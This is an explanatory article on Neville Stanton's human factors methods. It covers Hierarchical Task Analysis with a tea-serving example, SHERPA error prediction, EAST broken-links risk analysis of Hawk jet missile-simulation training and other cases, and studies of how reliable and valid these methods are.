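# Neville Stanton's human factors methods: Hierarchical Task Analysis, EAST and tests of how well they work

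## Choosing a method and carrying out a Hierarchical Task Analysis

Human factors, or ergonomics, studies how people interact with machines, tasks and organisations in order to improve safety and performance. It usually deals with sociotechnical systems, in which people, technology and organisations together achieve a goal that none of them could achieve alone. Examples include an airliner with its crew and controllers, or a hospital ward. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2013) roughly describe a typical human factors problem in *Human Factors Methods*: the system performs worse than its designers intended, the people in it behave in unexpected ways, the usual design and procurement checks missed the problem, and purely technical fixes do not solve it.

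A method is a set procedure for describing such a system, or for predicting or measuring how people perform in it. Some methods are as simple as an interview or a checklist, while others estimate the probability of human error as a number. Neville Stanton, emeritus professor of human factors engineering at the University of Southampton, has spent three decades codifying, extending and testing these methods. He is a chartered psychologist and a chartered engineer, and much of his applied work is on the cockpits of cars and aircraft.

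### From a defence review to a handbook

Stanton's best-known handbook grew out of a defence project. The Human Factors Integration Defence Technology Centre, partly funded by the UK Ministry of Defence, needed methods for designing military command and control systems. For *Human Factors Design Methods Review*, Salmon, Stanton and Walker (2003) searched textbooks, journals and earlier reviews and listed more than 200 techniques. They then removed any that were not freely available, ran only as software, did not suit command systems, closely resembled another on the list, or had never been used. That left 48 design methods to review in full, plus 58 evaluation methods for a companion review.

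The reviewers described all 48 methods under the same fourteen headings. Each entry includes the method's origin, a step-by-step procedure, a flowchart, a worked example, advantages and disadvantages, rough training and application times, and any evidence on reliability (whether repeated use gives the same result) and validity (whether the results agree with an outside standard). Many entries contain little evidence on reliability or validity.

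The first edition of *Human Factors Methods* (2005), by Stanton, Paul Salmon, Guy Walker, Chris Baber and Daniel Jenkins, describes more than ninety design and evaluation methods in this how-to style. The second edition (2013), which added Laura Rafferty as an author, describes 107. Its new final chapter illustrates the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), which combines several of the older methods.

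With a hundred methods to choose from, it is hard to pick one. Stanton and Young complained in *Is utility in the mind of the beholder* that practitioners could find little in the literature about how long a method takes to learn or apply, or what it offers over the alternatives. The handbook addresses this partly with its standard headings and partly with a methods matrix, a grid that shows which methods work together. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues explain in *Integrating human factors methods* that the matrix came from the methods review and the lack of practical advice on combining methods.

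A designer may want to know what mistakes passengers will make at a ticket machine that exists only as drawings. Nobody can observe passengers using it, so the designer needs a predictive method, and the handbook's section on human error identification contains several. One of them, SHERPA, has a short list of error types and is reputed to be easy to learn, but it takes extra work if the designer has no Hierarchical Task Analysis (HTA) to start from. HTA is the place to start for most readers of the handbook, because many of the other methods there also need one. That requirement largely explains HTA's popularity. *Studying expert behaviour in sociotechnical systems*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, calls it arguably the most popular task analysis method ever.

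### The idea behind HTA

An analyst using Hierarchical Task Analysis (HTA) breaks a goal into sub-goals and writes plans that state when people carry out each one. John Annett and Keith Duncan introduced the approach in 1967 and, with two colleagues, published the full statement in 1971, from research at the University of Hull. They were training operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. Analysts could learn very little from the established time-and-motion techniques about someone who spends a shift watching dials and deciding when to act, because those techniques recorded the movements of people doing repetitive manual work.

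In *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, Annett (2003) traces the method's theory to feedback control. Miller, Galanter and Pribram had proposed in 1960 that behaviour consists of nested loops called TOTE (Test, Operate, Test, Exit) units. Their usual example is a person hammering a nail, who checks whether it is flush, hits it if it isn't, checks again, and stops once it is. HTA's basic unit, the operation, has the same structure. It consists of a goal, an input that makes the goal active, an action, and feedback that the goal has been reached.

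In *Hierarchical task analysis*, Stanton (2006) identified only three governing principles. First, a task is an operation that the analyst defines by its goal, in measurable terms. Second, an operation breaks down into sub-operations, each with a sub-goal that the analyst judges by its contribution to the overall goal. Third, the relation between an operation and its sub-operations is inclusion, meaning that the parts make up the whole whether or not they happen in a fixed order.

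Why go to the trouble of a hierarchy? Annett's answer comes from systems analysis. If the errors of a system's components are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

$$\sigma_{total}^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2$$

Suppose two components have errors with standard deviations of 3 and 1. The total variance is 9 + 1 = 10. Halving the larger error removes 6.75 of that, and halving the smaller one removes 0.75. It is therefore more effective to look for the few large sources of error and leave the rest alone, and working down a tree of goals is an efficient way to find them.

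### The steps, with a mug of tea

Imagine a community centre where volunteers serve tea and a few have scalded themselves. All the details and numbers that follow are illustrative.

The analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis, because it determines which data to collect and how much detail to go into. Here the purpose is to reduce scalds among new volunteers. The analyst then sets the boundary of the task, which starts when a visitor asks for tea and ends when the visitor holds the mug, so washing up is excluded.

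The analyst then collects data. Annett recommends using as many independent sources as possible, often starting with interviews with experts, because direct observation tends to miss the rare events that matter most. Here the analyst would talk to experienced volunteers, watch a busy afternoon, and read the instruction card on the wall and the accident book. People cannot always report what they do. Annett recalls skilled operators who were unclear about which cues they used to make an important decision. An experiment that blocked one source of information at a time showed that they were unconsciously relying on the sound of the machinery rather than the sight of the product.

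The top goal should describe a state of affairs, such as "The visitor has a mug of tea to their taste, and nobody is hurt", and everyone with a stake should agree on it. To arrive at such a goal, Annett suggests asking what objective evidence will show that it has been attained, and what follows if it isn't. The centre's manager may care about the queue and the volunteers about not hurting their hands, and it is better to find that out before drawing the diagram.

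Next the analyst divides the goal into a handful of sub-goals; Salmon and colleagues suggest four or five. The sub-goals must not overlap, and together they must cover everything the parent goal requires. Each then gets the same treatment. A first draft might look like this:

```
0  Serve a visitor a mug of tea
   Plan 0: do 1; then 2 and 3 at the same time;
           when the water has boiled, do 4; then 5.
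```

1  Find out how the visitor takes tea

2  Boil the water
   Plan 2: do 2.1, then 2.2, then 2.3.
   2.1  Fill the kettle
   2.2  Switch the kettle on
   2.3  Confirm that the water has boiled

3  Set out the mug and ingredients
   Plan 3: do 3.1 and 3.2 in any order.
   3.1  Put a tea bag in the mug
   3.2  Fetch milk and sugar

4  Brew the tea
   Plan 4: do 4.1; repeat 4.2 until the tea is strong enough;
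           then do 4.3.
   4.1  Pour boiling water into the mug
   4.2  Check the colour of the tea
   4.3  Remove the tea bag

5  Complete the visitor's order
   Plan 5: if the visitor takes milk, do 5.1;
           if the visitor takes sugar, do 5.2; then do 5.3.
   5.1  Add milk
   5.2  Add sugar
   5.3  Hand the mug over
```

The numbers show each item's place in the hierarchy, so 4.1 is the first part of 4, and each extra digit marks a level further down. Only the plans give the order of work, and without them the hierarchy is little more than a list of parts. In *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies*, Huddlestone and Stanton (2016) distinguish six conventional types of plan.

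| Type of plan | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Do these in a fixed order | Fill the kettle, then switch it on |
| Non-linear | Do all of these, in any order | Tea bag in the mug; milk and sugar fetched |
| Simultaneous | Do these at the same time | Set out the mug while the water heats |
| Cyclical | Repeat until a condition holds | Check the colour until the tea is strong enough |
| Branching | Let a condition decide between two courses | Add milk if the visitor takes it; otherwise do nothing |
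| Selection | Pick one from several | At a supermarket till, take cash, card or cheque as the customer chooses |

The type of plan is a clue to what can go wrong. Annett notes that people forget steps in long sequences they seldom practise, apply the wrong rule when a plan requires a choice, and become distracted or overloaded when two things must happen at once.

### Deciding when to stop

An analyst could keep splitting a step like "add milk" until the analysis described individual muscle movements. To prevent this, Annett and Duncan proposed the P × C rule, under which the analyst stops when the probability of inadequate performance multiplied by its cost is acceptably low.

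Let one unit of cost be one wasted mug of tea, and let the centre accept an expected loss of 0.5 units per mug from any one operation. Volunteers get the milk wrong one time in ten, and putting it right costs 2 units, so P × C = 0.10 × 2 = 0.2. The analyst leaves 5.1 alone. Pouring goes wrong only one time in fifty, but a scald costs 50 units, so P × C = 0.02 × 50 = 1.0. Operation 4.1 needs splitting, although it fails a fifth as often as the milk:

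```
4.1  Pour boiling water into the mug
     Plan 4.1: do 4.1.1, then 4.1.2, then 4.1.3, then 4.1.4.
     4.1.1  Stand the mug on a flat surface
     4.1.2  Bring the spout over the mug
     4.1.3  Tilt the kettle until the water is 2 cm below the rim
     4.1.4  Return the kettle to its base
```

Suppose 4.1.3 accounts for most of the failures, with a probability of 0.015. Its product is 0.75, which is still over the limit, so an analyst following the rule literally would go down another level. Annett gives a more practical rule, that the analyst can stop after finding the source of the error and being able to propose a plausible remedy, as in this example.

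The rule is imprecise because analysts seldom have failure rates, and Annett accepts that they may have to estimate both figures. If the centre had rated a scald at 20 units, the product for pouring would have been 0.4 and the analyst would have stopped a level higher. But to apply the rule, the analyst must state why one branch deserves more attention than another, so others can dispute the reasoning. The right depth also depends on who does the task. A training programme for complete novices needs far more detail than a study of how experienced staff will cope with new equipment.

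Finally, the analyst takes the draft back to the volunteers, who point out that on a busy afternoon the kettle is usually still full from the previous visitor, so Plan 2 should read "if the kettle holds less than a mugful, do 2.1; then 2.2 and 2.3". Annett expects several rounds of review, partly because people who think hard about their own job remember exceptions, and partly because those who helped build the analysis are more willing to act on it.

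### Predicting errors with SHERPA

The finished hierarchy shows where the danger lies, but opinions differ on how much it helps in deciding what to do about it. Salmon and colleagues list among HTA's disadvantages that it yields mainly description and little that leads directly to a design solution. *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a guide from the US government's health research agency, AHRQ, lists the same disadvantage. Annett insists that analysis, as opposed to description, means finding the sources of failure and proposing remedies. Yet he concedes that HTA contains no set of diagnostic categories or stock of solutions, and that both depend on the analyst. The two positions are close, since a skilled analyst can get from the hierarchy to a remedy, while other people need a further tool.

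SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, is one such tool. David Embrey devised it in 1986 for the process industries, such as nuclear power and petrochemicals. The analyst classifies each bottom-level step of an HTA as action, checking, retrieval of information, communication or selection. Each class has its own list of error types, with 24 types across the five classes. Errors in an action include mistiming it, doing too little or too much, misaligning it, doing it to the wrong object and leaving it out. The analyst keeps the errors that someone who knows the task considers credible. For each one, the analyst records the consequence, whether that consequence is critical, any later step at which the person could recover, the probability and a remedy. Probability is low if the error has never happened, medium if it has happened before and high if it happens often.

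Step 4.1.3, tilting the kettle, is an action. "Operation in wrong direction" makes no sense for it, so the analyst drops that one. Three entries survive:

| Error | Consequence | Recovery | Probability | Critical? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much: volunteer pours past the mark | Near-boiling water runs over the hand | None | Medium | Yes | Dispenser that releases one mugful |
| Too little: volunteer stops early | Short measure | Immediate: pour again | Medium | No | Fill line inside the mug |
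| Misaligned: stream misses the mug | Water splashes the hand or worktop | None | Medium | Yes | Fixed stand for the mug under the outlet |

These remedies all change the equipment. SHERPA also has headings for training, procedures and organisation. The analyst judges every proposal by how well it would prevent the incident, what it would cost, and whether it is practicable and acceptable to users. In Baber and Stanton's analysis of programming a video recorder, which Salmon and colleagues reprint, the error listed for the step "check clock" was "check omitted". The recorder's clock might then be wrong, and no later step would reveal it. The proposed remedy was a clock that sets itself by radio signal, which removes the step. This is usually better than telling people to be more careful.

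SHERPA's predictions rest on judgement, so two analysts may disagree about which errors are credible. Researchers have since scored such predictions against the errors people actually made. Analysts also cannot use SHERPA to predict errors in steps that are missing from the underlying HTA.

### Where analyses go wrong

The instruction card on the centre's wall probably tells volunteers to fill the kettle to the line, boil it and pour. Copying those steps into numbered boxes would produce something that looks much like an HTA but misses the kettle that is already full, the volunteer who serves three people at once, and anything else that whoever wrote the card did not foresee. Annett advises asking what might happen as well as what should, and continuing to ask why people do each thing. He also warns against writing "do x" where "achieve state x" belongs. Action wording leaves out the feedback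 by which a person knows the step has worked. Missing or late feedback is a serious source of error in process plants, where a change of temperature may take hours to show up in a laboratory test.

Missing plans are the best-documented fault. Huddlestone and Stanton recount that when Andrew Shepherd watched a group of training officers try HTA in the 1970s, only one tried to record any plans. Novices in a 2013 study typically wrote a single plan, for the top level. Professionals also omit plans. In Ainsworth and Marshall's 1998 survey, half of the military reports contained an HTA, but only a minority had plans. Plans were more common in nuclear industry reports, and where they were missing, the tasks seemed to be simple sequences.

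Novices also struggle to build the hierarchy. Annett describes an experiment by Patrick, Gregov and Halliday in which students, after brief training, analysed either painting a door or making a cup of tea. Their work scored poorly on 13 criteria, especially on building an adequate hierarchy. Better training helped but did not solve the problem. The 2003 review calls HTA "easy to learn and easy to implement", but a few lines later says it needs a well-trained analyst. The evidence favours the second statement. When nine engineering students tried eleven methods on a car radio-cassette player, HTA took them the longest.

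Splitting tasks too far wastes effort and overwhelms the reader. Annett blames the habit, common in large organisations such as the military, of fixing the number of levels in advance, which gives too much detail in some places and too little in others. Huddlestone and Stanton found a different problem, repetition, in a published HTA of a Boeing 737's descent. The crew throttle back five times and lower the flaps five times, and the analysts had written out both operations in full each time, using 35 boxes, of which seven contained new information.

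The same paper also redesigns the notation. People new to HTA had told Ainsworth and Marshall that they sometimes misread the diagrams, and Huddlestone and Stanton offer an explanation from cognitive load theory, which concerns the demands a presentation puts on working memory. A reader of Plan 0 above has to remember "2 and 3 at the same time" while looking for 2 and 3 in the hierarchy. In the redesign, the links show the order of work. A double line joins operations that run in parallel, a bracket encloses those that can be done in any order, and a condition such as "repeat until on gate heading" appears in a rounded box directly above the sub-goals it governs. An operation that recurs gets its own small diagram and a label such as R1, and the main diagram refers to it, with the particular speed or flap setting filled in. The new diagrams look clearer, but in 2016 the case for them was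 theoretical, and Huddlestone and Stanton called for trials of whether people read, build and learn them faster.

### The objection that HTA describes only one way of working

Critics have a deeper objection, which no notation will fix, that an HTA sets out how people do a task now, or how they ought to do it, while skilled people in complex systems improvise. This is partly mistaken. Annett started from goals because people reach the same goal by different routes as circumstances change, and branching and selection plans exist to record those routes. Still, an HTA contains only the routes that somebody thought to write down. The hierarchy above, for example, doesn't include what to do if the community centre's kettle breaks.

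Cognitive work analysis, by contrast, describes the purposes of a system, the resources it contains and the limits on what anyone can do with them, and leaves open which path people take. For the tea, it would record that the centre needs hot water and that a kettle, an urn and a microwave can each supply it. In *Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis*, Salmon, Jenkins and colleagues (2010), including Stanton, compared analyses of a mission planning tool for military helicopters made with each method. The procedures and results were entirely different, but the researchers judged them highly complementary and recommended that designers use both. They compared only the content of the analyses, for a single tool, which is weaker evidence than showing that a design based on both works better. If there is time for only one method, HTA suits a task with known goals and known ways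 of reaching them, especially when a method such as SHERPA comes next, while cognitive work analysis has more to offer when the designer cannot say in advance how people will do the work.

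## Modelling a system with EAST and finding risks by breaking links

The Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) models who has to tell whom, and what, in a system. Researchers at the defence centre behind the 2003 methods review developed it for military and civil command work, in which many people and machines in different places pursue one goal. A volunteer making tea can see the kettle, the mug and the visitor, but nobody in an army headquarters sees everything. One officer has the orders, another knows the terrain, a radio operator has just heard from a unit in the field, and some information exists only as marks on a map. An HTA of that work leaves out most of the communication it requires.

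### From five methods to three networks

Walker, Gibson and colleagues (2006) described the original version of EAST in *Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST)* and tried it on data from the UK rail industry. More than 90 ergonomics methods were already available, so they combined five existing ones rather than invent another.

| Method | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical Task Analysis | The goals, and the order in which people pursue them |
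| Coordination demand analysis | How much teamwork each task needs, scored from 1 to 3 on skills such as communication and leadership |
| Communications usage diagram | Where people communicate and with what technology, with the drawbacks of each medium |
| Social network analysis | Who communicates with whom, and who is most central |
| Critical decision method | Interviews about key decisions, from which the analyst extracts the information people used |

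The analyst summarises the results in two diagrams. An operation sequence diagram charts who does what and when, and a propositional network links the items of information that the system uses.

Walker, Stanton and colleagues (2009), in *Using an integrated methods approach to analyse the emergent properties*, applied the full set to a British Army battlegroup headquarters on exercise. The staff planned a battle by working through seven set questions, and the pattern of communication changed with the work. Density, the share of all possible links that are in use, was 0.03 when the commander was briefing and 0.20 when the staff were reviewing plans together. The interviews identified eighteen key items of information, such as "enemy", "terrain" and "intention". Six of them were active during the fourth question and thirteen during the sixth. The communications diagram also showed some advantages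 of old equipment that a designer of digital replacements might overlook, such as paper plans staying usable after a good deal of damage.

Walker and colleagues concede that all this takes a long time. In a 2014 study of a submarine returning to periscope depth, Stanton dropped the intermediate methods and built three networks directly from a transcript of the crew's conversation. The task network contains activities and the dependencies between them. The social network contains agents, meaning any person, machine or organisation that sends or receives information, and the communications between them. The information network contains items of information and the connections between them. In *Distributed situational awareness (DSA) in sociotechnical systems (STS)*, Stanton reports that the submarine's social network had nine agents and 29 of the 72 (9 × 8) possible links, a density of 0.4.

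He then combined the networks to show which agents use which information during which task. This reflects his view of situation awareness, which roughly means knowing what is going on. Stanton treats it as a property of the whole system, including its equipment, in which each agent has only a partial view.

### Building the networks for the Hawk and the frigate

In 1982 an Exocet missile struck HMS Sheffield, killing twenty of the crew, who had detected it too late to react. The Royal Navy has since trained frigate crews with Hawk jets that fly low over the sea to imitate such a missile. The Hawk has no radar altimeter to measure its height above the water accurately, so the pilot judges height by eye from the waves. The Navy raised the minimum flying height after a Hawk hit the sea in 2000, and raised it again after less experienced military pilots joined the programme, which had relied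 on civilian contractors with long experience of fast jets.

Stanton and Harvey used this training as the first case for EAST broken links (EAST-BL) in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems* (online 2016, in print 2017). They interviewed one expert twice, the second time in depth, and added details from official documents.

The analyst starts by listing the agents and drawing an arrow wherever information passes from one to another. Stanton and Harvey found seven agents and 19 links. The agents include the pilot, the frigate, its crew, the regulator and the duty holder, who is personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying. The sea also counts as an agent because the pilot judges height from it, although it only sends information.

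The analyst builds the task network in the same way. It has ten tasks and 12 one-way links. One link runs from "issuing of risk-to-life document" to "revision of safe flying altitude", because the assessment in the document should inform the height limit. The information network has 50 undirected links between 25 items, such as altitude, boundaries, experience and the absence of a radar altimeter.

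Finally, the analyst combines the three networks, marking each item of information with the agents who hold it and grouping the items by task. The expert commented on the drafts throughout. The analyst needs the combined diagram in the next stage to find out what each link should carry.

### Measuring which nodes matter most

Network measures help the analyst decide where to look first. Stanton and Harvey relied mainly on sociometric status, which counts a node's links in both directions and divides by the number of other nodes:

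$$\text{status}_i = \frac{\text{links in}_i + \text{links out}_i}{g - 1}$$

Here *g* is the number of nodes in the network. In the network of ten tasks, "safe control of aircraft to simulate missile" has three incoming links and two outgoing links, so its status is (3 + 2) / 9 = 0.56. The pilot receives information from all six other agents and sends information to two, so the pilot's status is (6 + 2) / 6 = 1.33.

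A node is a key node if its status is higher than the mean for the network plus one standard deviation. In the submarine, the operations officer received 37 messages and sent 66, which gives a status of (37 + 66) / 8, or about 12.9. The officer of the watch scores 11.4 and the sound room 8.9. The mean for all nine agents is 5.4 and the standard deviation is 4.4, so the threshold is about 9.8. The two officers are therefore key nodes and the sound room is not, although it received more messages than anyone else. The threshold is a convention, and an analyst would be unwise to ignore a node just below it.

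In the Hawk case, the pilot was the only key agent. The key tasks were controlling the aircraft safely and issuing the risk-to-life document, and six items of information also passed the threshold. These scores are based on the number of links, not the number of messages as in the submarine case, so a report that a pilot files once a year counts as much as the continuous view of the waves.

A second measure, betweenness, counts how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. Controlling the aircraft scored highest among the tasks, at 45, which is unsurprising because that is the system's purpose. The measures mostly match what an informed reader would guess, and they are more useful for choosing where to begin in a large network than for finding risks.

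### Breaking the links

To find risks, the analyst takes one link and looks up the items of information that should pass along it. For each item, the analyst supposes that it does not arrive, writes down what would follow, and proposes a mitigation. The analyst then repeats this for every link in the social and task networks. These four entries condense some of Stanton and Harvey's:

| Link | Information lost | Risk | Mitigation |
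|---|---|---|---|
| Duty holder → pilot | Boundaries | Pilots do not know the limits for flying, or for identifying and reporting risks | Make the boundaries clear to pilots during the risk-to-life process |
| Pilot → duty holder | Near miss | The duty holder does not learn of near misses | Pilots report all relevant incidents |
| Issuing the risk-to-life document → revising the safe flying altitude | Risk severity | The severity assessment does not lead to a new height limit | Use the assessment when changing regulations and guidance |
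| Safe control of the aircraft → Navy training | Altitude | The Hawk's height does not imitate a missile well enough | Fly at a height realistic enough for training |

Breaking the link from duty holder to pilot gave eight risks, and breaking the link back gave another eight. Breaking all 19 social links and 12 task links gave 137 risks. The expert said that pilots differ in what they report to the duty holder because they have different ideas of what counts as a risk or a near miss. This suggests that at least one of the predicted failures already happens to some extent.

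The last two rows of the table show how reducing one risk can increase another. A duty holder can protect the pilot by raising the minimum height. But a Hawk that flies higher no longer resembles a sea-skimming missile, which appears late on radar and leaves the crew little time to respond. The higher limit therefore weakened the training of the frigate's crew, who would be in more danger if a real missile came. Stanton and Harvey present this movement of risk around the system as their main finding. Someone assessing only the safety of the aircraft could easily miss it, since the people who bear the new risk are on a ship.

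It is less clear that breaking the links uncovered the trade-off. Their description of the case, drawn from the expert and documents, already lists weaker training as a possible consequence of the higher limit. The example therefore shows that an analyst can use the method to set out such a conflict systematically. The demonstration would be stronger if the analysis produced a conflict that the expert had not mentioned.

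The mitigations are also weak, because most only restate the risk as an instruction. For example, the mitigation for the risk that pilots might not report near misses is that pilots must report them. By contrast, the SHERPA remedies for the tea task all changed the equipment. An analyst could propose a better reporting system or a radar altimeter here, but the procedure doesn't help them think of one.

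### Lost information in place of human error

Stanton and Harvey object that methods based on lists of error types, such as SHERPA, split a system into individual tasks and technologies, and so miss what happens between them. They also object to the term "human error". Researchers who prefer to speak of variability in human performance see a broad range of behaviour, with no clear line between correct action and error. Stanton and Harvey find it odd that some methods for analysing whole systems still include lists of error types.

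They start instead from the premise that most accidents, if not all, result at least partly from a failure to pass information between agents and tasks. They redescribe three British disasters in these terms. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left harbour without anyone telling the bridge whether the bow doors were shut, and it capsized. At Kegworth in 1989, pilots shut down the wrong engine because the aircraft had not shown them which one was on fire. At Ladbroke Grove in 1999, a train driver accelerated past a red signal, and the signals had not made clear that the line ahead was protected.

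The first two examples are persuasive because each leads to something a designer can change, such as an indicator on the bridge. Ladbroke Grove is harder, because calling it a failure of communication doesn't explain why the driver didn't take in the red signal. An analyst would still have to investigate what the driver could see and expected to see, much as in a study of human error. But the change of emphasis has support elsewhere in the discipline. The review *State of science: evolving perspectives on human error* concludes that research on individual error has been useful but that the field must move on to the failure of systems.

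Breaking links also covers fewer kinds of failure than the taxonomies it is meant to replace. The Hawk analysis covers only information that doesn't arrive, though information can also arrive late or be false. In 2023 Stanton listed wrong information among the matters that still needed work. One of his own cases is an Uber test vehicle's collision with a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Information was passing through the system, but much of it was wrong. The automation had classified the pedestrian first as an unknown object, then as a car and finally as a bicycle.

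Stanton and Harvey did not break the links in the information network because, they argue, information fails only when an agent or task fails to pass it on or use it, and the analyst has already covered that failure in the other two networks. This sensibly avoids counting the same failure twice, but Stanton does not always follow this approach. For accidents that have already happened, he uses a "broken nodes" version of EAST. In the Uber case, he marks eight of the 26 items of information as broken, along with nine of the 16 tasks and five of the 19 agents.

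### What to watch for

Stanton and Harvey built the Hawk model entirely from one expert's account and some documents. They had no recordings of pilots, duty holders or ships' crews talking to each other, so the model contains less detail than the submarine study and doesn't show how often each link is used. They point out that people inside an organisation could do this kind of analysis themselves without having to record and transcribe live operations. However, the analysis can't test the effect of breaking a link that the expert forgot or never knew about.

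The procedure ends when the analyst has broken every link for every item. The military guidance that Stanton and Harvey criticise, by contrast, recommends several ways of finding risks without stating how many to use or when to stop. But finishing the table only means that the analyst has covered everything in the model. Stanton and Harvey accept that nobody can know whether an EAST analysis is exhaustive and that it is sensible to assume it isn't. Later in the same paper, they call broken links a structured method for identifying all of the risks in a system, which is an overstatement.

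Filling in the table also takes judgement. Stanton and Harvey name eight items that the duty holder and the pilot share in the combined diagram. They also break eight items on the link from pilot to duty holder, but four of these (near misses, experience, skill and culture) are not among the shared items. The additions are reasonable, but another analyst might not have made them. Researchers have since compared the results that different analysts get with the method.

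Accidents usually need several things to go wrong together, but the analyst breaks links one at a time. Stanton and Harvey leave combinations to future research. The Hawk model's 31 links form 465 pairs and 4,495 groups of three, even before the analyst considers what each link carries. These are too many to work through by hand, so an analyst who wants to examine multiple failures needs a way to choose the plausible ones.

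The 137 risks have no ratings for likelihood or severity. The UK's military aviation regulator requires both, and uses them in a risk matrix to determine how senior the duty holder for each risk must be. SHERPA includes a rough rating of each. An analyst using broken links has to add the ratings afterwards. Otherwise, the duty holder will receive a long list that doesn't show that an aircraft flying too low is more urgent than a missing document.

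### Later work and systems that change over time

In *Using the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) broken-links approach*, Lane, Salmon and colleagues used the list of vulnerabilities differently. They modelled a darknet market, an anonymous website for trading drugs and stolen identities, to find links that the police might want to break. The critical links included the information involved in registering, depositing money, sending listing details to buyers and settling disputes.

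A more basic difficulty is that an ordinary EAST network puts a whole shift or operation into one diagram, so two agents who spoke only once appear connected throughout. *Analysing dynamic work systems using DynEAST* (2022) introduces DynEAST, a version in which the analyst builds a separate network for each short task, timestamps it and arranges the networks in sequence. Each network has a layer of agents and a layer of information, and links between the layers show which agents used which information.

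The researchers tried it on a night of railway maintenance in New South Wales in 2018. An observer followed the officer responsible for protecting the work teams from trains, noting whom the officer spoke to, when, and about what. This gave 40 small networks with seven agents and 37 items of information. Before work began, the teams had to clip and lock certain points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks. Team A never confirmed that it had done so, and the officer did not ask before authorising the team to enter the track at 00:31. A conventional EAST diagram would have hidden this omission, because Team A and the officer discussed the same points later, when the clips came off, and a single permanent link would have covered both occasions.

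DynEAST also lets an analyst work out who could have known something at a given moment and how old their information was. The signaller heard the plan for protecting the worksite at 21:05, so the signaller's information was fifty minutes old when the work teams received the plan at 21:55.

These gains are useful to anyone investigating a missed check, though part of the idea is older. The army study had already compared networks for different phases of planning, and *Analysing dynamic work systems using DynEAST* acknowledges that analysts can cut an ordinary EAST model into time slices. DynEAST adds formal links between agents and information within each slice, which allow measurements across both, but it needs more data, more training and network software. The railway observer followed only one person, so the model omits any confirmation that did not go through that officer. The researchers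 described what happened on one night without breaking any links, so the study does not address the problem of several simultaneous failures.

Research beyond EAST also neglects time. David (2024) argues that human factors research on coordination relies mainly on static approaches and often overlooks techniques sensitive to timing.

In *Systems Human Factors and Ergonomics Methods*, Jackson, Read and colleagues (2025) surveyed applications of methods for analysing whole systems and found that use of these methods has grown over time. They suggested that increasingly complex problems may require analysts to adapt the methods or use more than one. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on ships' crews and remote operators, recommends EAST for finding the communication bottlenecks that may have contributed to accidents involving two warships, the USS Fitzgerald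 and the Helge Ingstad.

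## Testing whether the methods give repeatable and correct results

Filling in a SHERPA table or breaking every link in an EAST model gives an analyst a list of predictions, but most published applications don't go on to test them. In *What price ergonomics?* (1999), Stanton and Young complained that ergonomists took the validity of their methods for granted and seldom tested it. They thought this was partly because researchers stick to one or two methods that they know and trust, and have often developed themselves.

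They compared the problem to shooting with a rifle. Reliability is how closely the shots group together, and validity is how near they land to the centre of the target. A tight group can be in the wrong place, but widely scattered shots can't all be in the centre. To measure both, they trained eight people in each of ten popular methods and observed 30 people using a radio-cassette machine. These are some of the correlations they found, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

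| Method | Reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Keystroke level model | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Observation, to predict errors | 0.89 | -0.14 |
| SHERPA | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Hierarchical Task Analysis | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The keystroke level model did well, but analysts use it to add up standard times for small actions, which is easier than predicting errors. Observation gave consistent predictions of error, but they were slightly worse than chance. The score for HTA is hard to interpret because an HTA contains no predictions of its own.

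Stanton and Young also estimated the financial cost of inaccuracy by multiplying a method's validity by the money a better design would bring in, then subtracting the cost of the work. If the design would bring in $500,000 and the work costs $100,000, the keystroke level model returns $284,500 and SHERPA only $19,000. The formula is crude, since validity here is a correlation, not the share of the profit a company will collect, but it shows how an inaccurate method can cost more than it saves.

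### Hits, misses and false alarms

Stanton and Young proposed scoring methods by signal detection, a framework that engineers and psychologists had used to study radar and perception. For error prediction, every possible error goes into one of four boxes:

| | Users made the error | Users did not make it |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst predicted it** | Hit (H) | False alarm (FA) |
| **Analyst did not predict it** | Miss (M) | Correct rejection (CR) |

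Two rates follow from the counts:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{H}{H+M} \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{FA}{FA+CR}$$

Neither is enough alone, because an analyst who predicts everything gets a perfect hit rate. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts and runs from -1 to +1:

$$MCC = \frac{H \times CR - FA \times M}{\sqrt{(H+FA)(H+M)(CR+FA)(CR+M)}}$$

In an invented case, an analyst considers 200 possible errors and users make 50 of them. The analyst scores 30 hits, 20 misses, 20 false alarms and 130 correct rejections. The hit rate is 30/50 = 0.60 and the false alarm rate is 20/150 = 0.13. The MCC is (3,900 - 400) / 7,500 = 0.47. The analyst is right about 160 of the 200 errors, or 80%, which sounds much better than 0.47, but someone who predicted no errors at all would be right about 75%.

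The MCC has a weakness too, because it rises when the list includes absurd errors that nobody would predict or make. Adding 1,170 such errors would raise the analyst's correct rejections to 1,300 and the MCC to 0.58, with no improvement in skill.

Many older studies instead use the sensitivity index, which is the average of the hit rate and one minus the false alarm rate. The analyst above scores (0.60 + 0.87) / 2 = 0.73. Guessing gives 0.5 on this index and 0 on the MCC, so a sensitivity of 0.73 and an MCC of 0.47 can describe the same performance.

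### Predicting errors at a vending machine and on a flight deck

In 1998 Stanton and Stevenage tested SHERPA on a vending machine over three trials. In *Predicting pilot error*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2008) report mean sensitivities of 0.76, 0.74 and 0.73, and call these "very acceptable levels of validity". These scores are roughly halfway between guessing and perfection. In *Task Analysis for Error Identification*, Baber and Stanton put SHERPA's accuracy in the same study at 75%, but with a mean of 15.4 false alarms.

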